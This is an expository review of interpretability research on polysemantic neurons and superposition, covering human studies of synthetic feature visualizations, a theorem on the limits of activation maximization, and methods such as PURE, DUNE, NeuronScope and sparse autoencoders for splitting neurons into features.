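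The input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. Each is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the compressed space. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on features that the researchers designated as important:

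$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

With five features and two dimensions, the network stores more features as they become sparser. If features are active all the time, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

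The ReLU lets two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Suppose the features are equally important and $W = [1, -1]$. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the network computes 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and the ReLU turns the −1 into the correct value, 0. Without the ReLU, the −1 would remain as an error. Elhage and colleagues found that linear networks never store more features than they have dimensions.

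In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with a value of 1 and all the columns have length one, each other feature's output before the bias and ReLU is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the active feature's. This is 0.31 for the two neighbours and −0.81 for the two features farther away. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' outputs. The bias also lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.69, though longer columns can offset some of this loss.

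The network can give the wrong outputs when two features are active at once. Suppose the features are numbered in order around the pentagon, and features 1 and 3 both equal 1. With the same bias, the outputs for both are zero, while the output for feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, is 0.31.

The harm depends on how often this happens. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active in about 8% of inputs, or a fifth of those where any feature is active. At 99% sparsity, the figure is about 0.1% of all inputs, or 2% of those where any feature is active. A dropped feature causes an error almost every time it occurs. As features become rarer, collisions decline much faster, so at some point storing more features is worth the occasional confusion. In the experiments, the change from one arrangement to another was often abrupt.

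Larger layers have room for many more features. At most 512 directions in a 512-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but two random directions there typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 in magnitude, so an active feature interferes little with any one other feature. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

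In this model, the ReLU acts on the reconstructed features, not on the compressed numbers, so nothing encourages the features to line up with either of the two compressed dimensions. Elhage and colleagues usually call a dimension a "neuron" only when something encourages features to line up with it. The pentagon shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but it is less direct evidence about neurons like the one for cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues found that both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can form in their toy models, but considered it "very unclear" what to generalize to real networks.

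### Other explanations for mixed responses

Superposition is the claim that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. If the claim is true, some neurons must respond to several features. But observing a neuron that responds to both cats and cars does not prove superposition.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) mentions a simpler possibility, that the features are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the neurons compute $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so the layer has room for both without interference. The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues deliberately did much the same thing, and it removed most of the clean detectors from a layer without adding any features.

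Goh and colleagues suggested another cause after finding neurons in CLIP that responded to concepts with similar-looking names. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. They called these neurons "conjoined". Early in training, a neuron might respond to two words because they look alike, and then learn the other facets of both. They hadn't ruled out coincidence, since any two concepts have many facets that could overlap. Conjoined neurons might also be an efficient way to pack concepts together, which would fit the superposition hypothesis.

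Noise during training is a third possible cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the hypothesis that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages a network to store features redundantly across several neurons. Bau and colleagues had trained a network without dropout and found more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. This result doesn't suggest that dropout is the main cause, but counting detectors only indirectly measures how many neurons mix concepts.

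Mixing can also happen by accident, even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work on this by Lecomte and colleagues. Random starting weights can lead several features to end up on the same neuron, and a training penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there.

If a shortage of neurons were the main cause, wider layers should have cleaner neurons. Bau and colleagues had tested something close to this prediction in 2017, before anyone had proposed superposition for these networks. When they tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels, many more concepts had a detector, but widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 brought no significant increase. The initial gain fits a shortage of neurons. The lack of further gains might mean that 768 channels already covered the concepts useful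 for recognizing scenes, or that something other than width kept the remaining features mixed.

Superposition is hard to test directly in a real network because the test requires counting features, and researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues treated a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Labels for individual neurons can't provide the count, however many triggers they list. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that showing superposition would require recovering more separate features from a layer's activations than the layer has neurons.

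## 2020 to 2024: Testing whether synthetic images explain neurons

For more than a decade, synthetic images were judged mostly by the researchers who had made them. In 2020, two groups began showing such images to other people and scoring their answers.

Gale and colleagues asked volunteers whether 100 synthetic images of an AlexNet neuron had an object in common. They tested 3,299 neurons, with five or six viewers for each. Viewers rarely agreed that the images shared an object in the hidden layer fc6, and agreement was nearly as rare in the last convolutional layer, where at least 80% of viewers saw a common object for only 4.3% of the channels. But the examples used to train viewers taught them to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a neuron that responded only to fur would have counted as a failure.

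A prediction test avoids this problem because the viewer doesn't have to name anything. Someone who understands what a neuron responds to should be able to predict which new photographs will excite it.

### Picking the photograph that excites a channel

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images explain channels in InceptionV1. Each participant saw two photographs, one from those that excite a chosen channel most and one from those that excite it least, beside nine reference images that strongly excite the channel and nine that minimally excite it. The participant had to pick the photograph that belonged with the exciting set, and guessing would be right half the time.

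One condition used synthetic reference images, made with the method and diversity term from *Feature Visualization*. Another used photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. A third had no reference images.

The first experiment tested ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, on 45 channels. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and did little better than chance with no images. With photographs they were also more confident and almost four seconds faster.

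The second experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of them without such experience, on 80 other channels. The experts did no better than the rest. With the full set of 18 reference images, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. The synthetic score was ten points lower than in the first experiment, which suggests that it depends a good deal on which channels are tested.

In some of the trials, participants saw just one exciting image and no others, which is the closest any of these experiments came to testing the one-image claim. In these trials they were right 64% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. To see how little 64% is, suppose that a viewer knows the answer in a fraction $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest. The accuracy is then

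$$p = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)$$

A score of 64% corresponds to $k = 0.28$, so a single synthetic image was enough to choose between the two photographs in only 28% of trials, even though they came from opposite extremes. By the same calculation, a single photograph used instead was enough in 46%.

Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen channels with channels picked because their images were easy to interpret. Scores were slightly higher for the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant. Published galleries may therefore be less misleading than critics feared, at least for this task.

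### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

Supporters of synthetic images could object that the task did not test their main advantage, which is helping viewers separate what activates a channel from what usually appears with it. The top photographs for a channel that responds to feathers will include birds, along with their beaks, claws and the sky behind them. A synthetic image should contain only what raises the activation.

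Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to measure this advantage. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a channel and covered part of each with a plain square. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more. A viewer who knows that the channel responds to a dog's head should pick the copy in which the head is visible.

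The study had 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each condition of the main experiment, and tested 18 channels from nine layers of InceptionV1. Participants were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 67% with synthetic images, and between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The two lead authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd.

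People can beat chance without any reference images because photographs have a subject. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. With synthetic images, people scored about seven points higher than they did without reference images and about four points higher than either rule. Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that synthetic images explain what causes a neuron to activate better than photographs do. They acknowledged that a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters, which limits how well anyone could do.

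### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

All of this work concerned one network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the earlier task of picking a photograph to nine networks that differed in size, design and training data. The largest training set had 400 million images. More than 1,900 people took part, and the study covered 767 neurons and channels.

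Accuracy was about 80% for every network when the reference images were photographs. It was lower with synthetic images for all seven convolutional networks. The researchers did not test synthetic images on the two vision transformers because they had no method they trusted for making them. Synthetic images were clearly better for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small misleading changes to its input than for the standard version, but photographs were still far more helpful.

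| Experiment | Synthetic images | Photographs | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Second experiment, 18 reference images | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Second experiment, one reference image | 64% | 73% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023, nine networks | below photographs in all seven networks tested | about 80% | not tested |

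The most important result of the 2023 study came from a slightly harder version of the task. In the standard version, the exciting photograph ranked within about the top 200 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same reference images but replaced that photograph with one at the 99th percentile of activation, which about 13,000 others exceed. Accuracy with synthetic reference images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs as references also dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Extreme images of either kind therefore reveal little about what moderately excites a neuron.

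One possible reason is that moderate activations come from different kinds of input than the strongest ones do. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this unlikely because a histogram of a channel's activations over all photographs has a single hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate bump for the strongest images. But a histogram shows only how common each level of activation is. A channel that responds strongly to cats and somewhat less strongly to cars could also have a smooth histogram. Responses do differ by level in CLIP, where one neuron responded most strongly to the word "Ghana" but its medium activations came mostly from something else.

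Other work suggests that the weaker responses matter. Gale and colleagues describe an fc6 neuron whose 60 strongest images included 59 monarch butterflies. Those 59 were 5% of the 1,241 butterflies in the test, and 72 butterflies did not activate the neuron at all. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from everything else, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. This is partly because butterflies made up less than 0.2% of all the images, so even a fairly selective neuron would have many false alarms. Still, "butterfly detector" is a poor description of when the neuron fires.

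Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that a neuron's highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. Inputs that activate the neuron less are often very different from those that activate it most, and can't be reliably predicted from them. They therefore describe each neuron by a weighted combination of concepts instead of a single label. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced comparison of five leading methods for describing vision neurons, this method did best by a sizeable margin.

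### Why photographs did as well or better

Photographs had an advantage in the picking task because the test images were photographs. A participant who sees nine birds can pick the bird without knowing that only the feathers matter. This doesn't help in the covering task, where both copies show the same bird, and photographs had no lead there. This suggests that part of their lead in the picking task came from matching things that merely accompany the feature. However, the reference images raised accuracy in the covering task by only about seven points, so a modest difference might have gone undetected.

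Borowski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their test favoured photographs, and replied that natural inputs are the right test because people usually want to know how a network behaves on them. This is a fair reply if the aim is prediction, but synthetic images may still reveal something about a neuron that photographs rarely show, as they did for the flowers in channel 2 of the AlexNet copy that Yosinski and colleagues studied.

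Synthetic images also push neurons outside their normal range of activation. In the 2023 study, the program adjusted the diversity term for each channel so that every synthetic image excited the channel at least as strongly as the photograph that excited it most. Polysemantic neurons may also have lowered the scores, because their reference images mix unrelated things.

Participants may also have succeeded partly by elimination. If the nine least exciting photographs all show corn, and one of the two test photographs does too, the other must be the answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature. Guessing would have given 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The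 2023 scores for these networks, 83% and 80%, were about 23 and 26 points above what elimination alone can achieve, which puts the vision transformer ahead of ResNet-50.

Elimination inflates the scores, but it can't fully explain why participants scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images. When participants saw one exciting reference image and no unexciting ones, their scores were still nine points higher with photographs.

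### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a cause inside the network. If a synthetic image for the "cat" neuron shows what the network uses to recognize cats, the image should activate many of the same hidden neurons as photographs of cats do.

They tested this on the class neurons of InceptionV1. For each layer, they compared the list of activations from one image with the list from another, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both images put the layer's neurons in the same order from least to most active, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Call the average correlation $s_{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of one class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{syn}}$ for a photograph and a synthetic image of its class. The score for the layer is

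$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as closely as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane would.

The average score across classes stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the network processes synthetic images and photographs along largely different paths, so the synthetic images do not explain how it processes photographs.

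The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. A synthetic image with strange colours and no background will differ from a photograph in the early layers, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that these low-level differences are harmless. They consider differences in the middle layers more serious, because neurons there respond to parts of objects. But the correlation counts every neuron in a layer equally, including the many that don't affect the class score. An image might activate the few neurons that matter for "cat" as a photograph would and still have a low correlation. The test does show that the layer as a whole responds differently to the synthetic image than to a photograph.

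The same paper shows that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What a maximum guarantees about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better method of visualization could solve the problem, and proved that none based on maximizing can come with a guarantee. Their theorem treats a neuron as a function $f$ from images to activations. An image is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and activations also lie between 0 and 1. The visualization is assumed to be perfect and gives the viewer four things: the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations,

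$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

The viewer may use any rule to turn these into a prediction of $f(x)$ for every other image. The viewer can always fall back on guessing the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image, which is never wrong by more than half the range.

The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee anything better if the viewer knows only that $f$ is a neural network, even one trained to fit its data as well as possible. For any rule and any such $f$, there is another network $f'$ with the same four values for which the rule's worst error is at least half the range. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't be sure of telling whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

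The surprising part is how little extra knowledge helps. The guarantee fails for convex functions, and even for a weighted sum of two inputs. Let $x_1$ be the amount of cat in an image and $x_2$ the amount of car, each between 0 and 1, and let

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

with both weights positive. The best image is always $(1, 1)$, a full cat and a full car, with an activation of 1, and the worst is always $(0, 0)$, with an activation of 0. A cat alone gives $w_1$, which could be 0.9 or 0.1. The picture is the same in both cases, so it can't reveal whether the neuron mainly detects cats or cars. With only one input, the two known points determine the whole line, and the guarantee holds.

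This part of the result depends on each pixel having its own limits. If the norm of the image is fixed instead, as in 2009, the best image for a weighted sum is proportional to the weights, so it shows mostly cat in one case and mostly car in the other. For neural networks in general, fixing the norm doesn't help, because a network can have a second, lower peak without moving the highest one.

A limit on how fast the activation can change would help. If it can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

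$$f(x) \ge f_{\max} - L\,\lVert x - x_{\max}\rVert$$

and every image close enough to the best one must also have a high activation. When $L$ is small, this lets the viewer tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. But ImageNet classifiers can change their answer after changes too small to see, so their $L$ is not small.

The theorem is the most general argument against the one-image claim, because it shows that even a perfect search may yield an image that doesn't describe the neuron. But it concerns the worst case, and networks trained on photographs may be much better behaved than the worst function with the same maximum. It therefore doesn't rule out that synthetic images are useful in practice, and the participants who scored 82% did learn something from them. The theorem also assumes that the viewer sees only the two extremes. Photographs that excite a neuron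 to various known degrees provide further points on the function, so showing a range of them may be more useful than showing only the top nine.

### Replies and newer images

Supporters of activation maximization had acknowledged its limits. *Feature Visualization* stated that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and recommended using it with real examples. Geirhos and colleagues also consider it useful, but they advise using it to find hypotheses about a neuron, not to confirm them. Olah and colleagues had taken a similar approach when studying curve detectors.

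Other researchers responded by improving the images. Fel and colleagues, whose MACO method holds an image's frequencies fixed, added a mask that fades out the areas that mattered least during the search, so that viewers are less likely to read meaning into them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a repeat of the covering task on three networks. The experiment compared MACO, with and without the mask, with the older images and with no images. It didn't include photographs, so it can't show whether the newer images work better than photographs.

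Görgün and colleagues tested their VITAL images on 58 people in three tasks, and VITAL did better than the other synthetic methods in all three. In the hardest task, which gave participants no hint of the class, the median similarity between their answers and the correct class was more than 0.2 higher with VITAL than with the other methods. VITAL copies the activation patterns of real images, so this result fits the finding that real images carry information the older synthetic ones lacked.

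The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that can't be solved by elimination. Participants either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and 377 people passed the checks. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks. Each participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active together, so the scores don't show how much each one helped. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, although it had the lowest score for clicking. A viewer's sense of having understood a picture, which most early claims about synthetic images relied on, is therefore weak evidence that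 they have understood it.

### Two concepts can produce the same score as one

These experiments are strong evidence against the one-image claim. A single synthetic image was enough to decide about a quarter of the easiest trials, and even nine varied images barely helped with photographs at the 99th percentile. The experiments are much less informative about the one-concept claim, because a neuron with two unrelated triggers can get any score that a neuron with one trigger can get.

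If a neuron responds equally to cats and cars, and half the exciting test photographs show each, a participant whose nine reference images include both can recognize either and score 100%. A participant who sees only a single clear picture of a cat will be right when the test photograph shows a cat and will have to guess when it shows a car, for a score of 75%. The average score is also 75% for a neuron that responds only to cats but whose picture is so murky that half the viewers can't make it out, because those viewers guess and the others are right.

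An experimenter would have to score the cat trials and the car trials separately to tell these cases apart, or ask whether the reference images show the same thing. Gale and colleagues' question about shared objects comes closer to this than the forced choices do. But a "no" in their study could mean that the pictures showed several unrelated objects, one texture, or nothing recognizable, so the low percentages for hidden neurons don't measure how many of them mix concepts.

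## 2022 to 2026: Splitting a neuron's responses into separate features

To score the cat and car trials separately, an experimenter first has to sort the neuron's inputs into cats and cars. Several groups developed ways to do this automatically, so that each kind of input gets its own description. Other researchers tried to explain directions in a layer's activations instead of individual neurons. They trained a second network to find these directions, hoping that each would represent one concept.

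### Sorting images by what excites the neuron

The clustering that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 could separate photographs by properties that the neuron under study ignores. PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, avoids this by grouping photographs according to how much each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributes to the chosen neuron $k$:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

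Here $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the activations of neurons $i$ and $k$. If neuron $k$ is an active ReLU neuron that takes its input directly from the layer below, the derivative is the weight between the two neurons. In that case, a lower neuron with a weight of zero contributes nothing, however active it is.

Dreyer and colleagues collected the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in the penultimate layer of three ResNet classifiers. They used k-means to divide each neuron's images into two groups, and treated each group as a "virtual" neuron. For one neuron in ResNet-50, the two groups were lipsticks and boars. For another, they were printed letters and orcas.

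Because they fixed the number of groups at two, a neuron with three triggers didn't separate cleanly, and a neuron with one trigger still got two groups. They also tried three, four and five groups. They found that the groups often moved closer together as their number rose, and took this as a sign that most neurons respond to one kind of thing. Splitting made a larger difference for a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons.

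To measure success, they cropped each photograph to the part that excited the neuron and used CLIP to compare the crops. Crops should be similar within a group and different between groups. They point out that this score can penalize a correct answer. One neuron seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP places windmills far from dogs, so the score favours splitting a neuron that plausibly has one trigger.

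### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

PURE produces sorted photographs, but its virtual neurons are not part of the network, so nobody can run activation maximization on them directly. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, turn the groups into working parts. Their method, DUNE, treats each neuron separately:

1. Run a large set of images through the network and collect the inputs that most excite the neuron. Each position in an image counts as a separate input.
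2. For each input, multiply the activations $q$ of the layer below by the neuron's weights $w$, entry by entry. This gives a list of contributions, much as in PURE. Scale every list to length one, so that the next step compares which lower neurons contributed and not how strongly.
3. Cluster the lists with HDBSCAN, a method that looks for dense groups of points and leaves isolated points out.
4. Create a subunit for each cluster. Divide the neuron's weights among the subunits, so that each one is connected mainly to the lower neurons that drive its cluster.
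5. Add up the subunits' outputs and pass the sum to the rest of the network.

The subunits' weights $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(K)}$ always add up to the original weights, and therefore

$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} w^{(c)} \cdot q = w \cdot q$$

The rest of the network receives the same number as before.

DUNE and PURE can only separate triggers that reach a neuron through different neurons in the layer below. Suppose a neuron adds up the activations of four lower neurons, for whiskers, fur, wheels and windscreens, each with a weight of 1. A cat gives the contributions $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and a car gives $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, so clustering yields one subunit for each. But if a single lower neuron responds to both cats and cars and supplies most of the activation, their contributions look almost the same and clustering can't separate them.

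Bağcı and colleagues ran their main test on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. DUNE split the layer's 768 units into about eight subunits each on average. Classification accuracy was 84.29%, compared with 84.3% for the original network, a difference within rounding. Splitting the layer took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor, and the network then ran about 17% slower.

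They also tested how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images, including images that activate it only weakly. The average correlation was 0.10 for the original units and 0.34 for the subunits. Splitting the weights at random into a similar number of parts gave only 0.13, so the improvement comes from the clusters. Even with a correlation of 0.34, a single concept explains only about 12% of the variation in a typical subunit's activation.

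In another experiment, they tried to make a captioning model leave out one object, such as a cake, by suppressing the subunits that supported answering "yes" when the model was asked whether the image contained it. At the best setting, 69% of the captions no longer mentioned the object, and 56% of the other objects stayed in. With the original units, the best setting removed the object from 55% of captions and kept 41% of the other objects. This is better evidence than a gallery of top images because it shows that the subunits have fairly specific effects on what the model does.

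These results are weaker evidence about ordinary hidden neurons. The 768 units are the outputs of a linear step that compresses 3,072 activations, and no ReLU or similar function acts on each unit separately. The network's concepts are therefore less likely to line up with individual units.

The number of subunits is also a poor measure of how many concepts a unit responds to. HDBSCAN infers the number of clusters from the data, but Bağcı and colleagues adjusted its settings to get about as many subunits as the methods they compared it with had features. With the 60,000 strongest inputs for each unit, they got about four subunits per unit, and 673 of the 768 units split. With 400,000 inputs they got about eight subunits per unit, and more than eleven when they also allowed smaller clusters.

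### Sorting descriptions instead of inputs

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for language models, but clusters written statements about a neuron. GPT-4o reads passages that strongly activate the neuron, writes explanations, and breaks them into single conditions. HDBSCAN groups the conditions by meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites one description from each group up to five times. After each attempt, another language model uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

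They applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons had an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. Rewriting the descriptions raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in one layer of Llama. They compared scores only for the method with and without rewriting, which shows that rewriting helps, but not that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one.

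The number of meanings is probably too high. For one Llama neuron, the three descriptions are the town name "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and town names in general. The third includes the other two, so the neuron may well respond to one concept.

| Method | What it clusters | Number of groups | How its authors measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifaceted feature visualization (2016) | Photographs, by the activations of a whole layer | 10, set by hand | Their own view of the synthesized images |
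| PURE (2024) | The 100 strongest images, by contributions from the layer below | 2, set by hand; 3 to 5 also tried | Similarity of image crops according to CLIP |
| DUNE (2026) | Up to 500,000 of the strongest inputs, by contributions from the layer below | Inferred, with adjusted settings | Similarity of top images, AI judges, prediction from one concept, accuracy |
| NeuronScope (2026) | Statements about the neuron, by meaning | Inferred | Correlation between predicted and real activations |

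The three newer methods have more objective tests than the 2016 work, but none of them was tested on human viewers.

### Learning a longer list of features

Splitting each neuron separately can find the same concept many times. In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons each responded to a different breed of dog and also to cars. Splitting both neurons would produce two subunits for cars. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy.

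A sparse autoencoder analyses the whole layer at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such networks on the activations of a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Let $x$ be the list of 512 activations for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The encoder turns it into a longer list of feature activations:

$$f_i = \max\big(0,\; e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

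The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up a fixed direction $d_i$ for each feature, in proportion to the feature's activation:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most feature activations to zero. Each direction has length one because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

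In the example with dogs and cars, a car gives the activations $(1, 1)$. The autoencoder could rebuild these from the directions of the two breeds, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with feature activations that sum to 2. It could also use one car feature with the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and an activation of about 1.41. Since 1.41 is less than 2, the penalty is lower with the single car feature.

The penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. If only one feature is present, with a true strength of $s$, training minimizes $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$. The minimum is at $f = s - \lambda/2$, so the reconstruction is too weak, and a feature with a strength below $\lambda/2$ disappears.

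Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train language models whose neurons each responded to a single concept. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons still mixed concepts. This happens because training reduces the model's loss, and a neuron that responds to several concepts can lower the loss more than a neuron that responds to one. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects one context, the model predicts that word perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among the other three words in the other contexts. Its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two of the contexts, the model always narrows the next word to two, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

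### Comparing neurons with learned features

To compare neurons with features, one author scored 162 of them without knowing which were which. The scores reflected how specific an explanation was and how well it fitted both the texts that activated the unit and the words that the unit made more likely. Samples came from the whole range of activations, not just the highest. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and units that scored above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

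In an automated test, the language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to judge which words the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The feature's direction spreads over many neurons, 27 of them with absolute weights of at least 0.1. The neuron whose activity correlates most strongly with the feature responds to a mixture of languages, with Arabic only a small part, so a researcher who looked only at individual neurons would probably have missed the feature. When Bricken and colleagues switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

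This is strong evidence that this model's features are easier to understand than its neurons. But the model has only one layer, and results for a language model may not apply to image classifiers.

### Activation maximization on learned features

A learned feature's activation has a gradient, like a neuron's, so a program can synthesize an image that activates it. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, did this for features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that works on compressed images. They chose denoising steps at which a feature was often active, searched for the compressed image that most activated it at those steps, and decoded the result into a picture.

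The search started from an image that the generator produced while the same feature was artificially amplified. Without this starting image, the search produced only fine-grained noise, both for the layer's own channels and for learned features.

The synthetic pictures for one raw channel mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Those for another showed butterfly-like shapes at one step and noise at two others. One learned feature gave coloured strokes from the top left to the bottom right. The images in the data set that activated it had no object in common, but all had a diagonal composition, which would have been hard to see without the synthetic picture. Another learned feature produced human figures.

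Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the autoencoder greatly improves the pictures, but they judged the results by eye and show only two raw channels and two learned features in detail. They also tuned the settings separately for channels and features, using different penalties and amplifying the starting images ten times as much for features, so the settings may explain part of the difference.

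The first raw channel may not be polysemantic. The real images that activated it most all showed animals, including dogs, cats and bears, which fit one broad concept. Its synthetic image reached an activation of 14.3, far above the usual 3 to 5, and the researchers blame such extreme optima for the poor pictures. But the diagonal feature's synthetic image was clear even though it reached 10.6, while real images had never activated that feature above about 4.

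### Objections to learned features

Some researchers argue that learned features are unnecessary. Others object that the list of features depends on choices unrelated to the network under study, such as the length of the list. In one of the larger autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues trained, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. Whether an autoencoder learns one feature for "the" or a hundred depends on how many features the researcher asks for.

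The list can also change when training starts from different random weights. Bağcı and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder three times each on the same DINOv2 activations, matched the directions from different runs, and measured how similar the matched directions were. The table lists this similarity alongside their other results. Coherence is the similarity among a unit's strongest images, and prediction is the correlation described above, multiplied by 100.

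| Units | Coherence | Prediction from one concept | Accuracy (%) | Activations reproduced (%) | Similarity between runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 | – |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 | 47.8 | 13.3 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3 | 99.97 | 13.4 |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2 | 88.6 | 81.2 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 | 78.1 |
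| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 86.9 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 | 91.7 |

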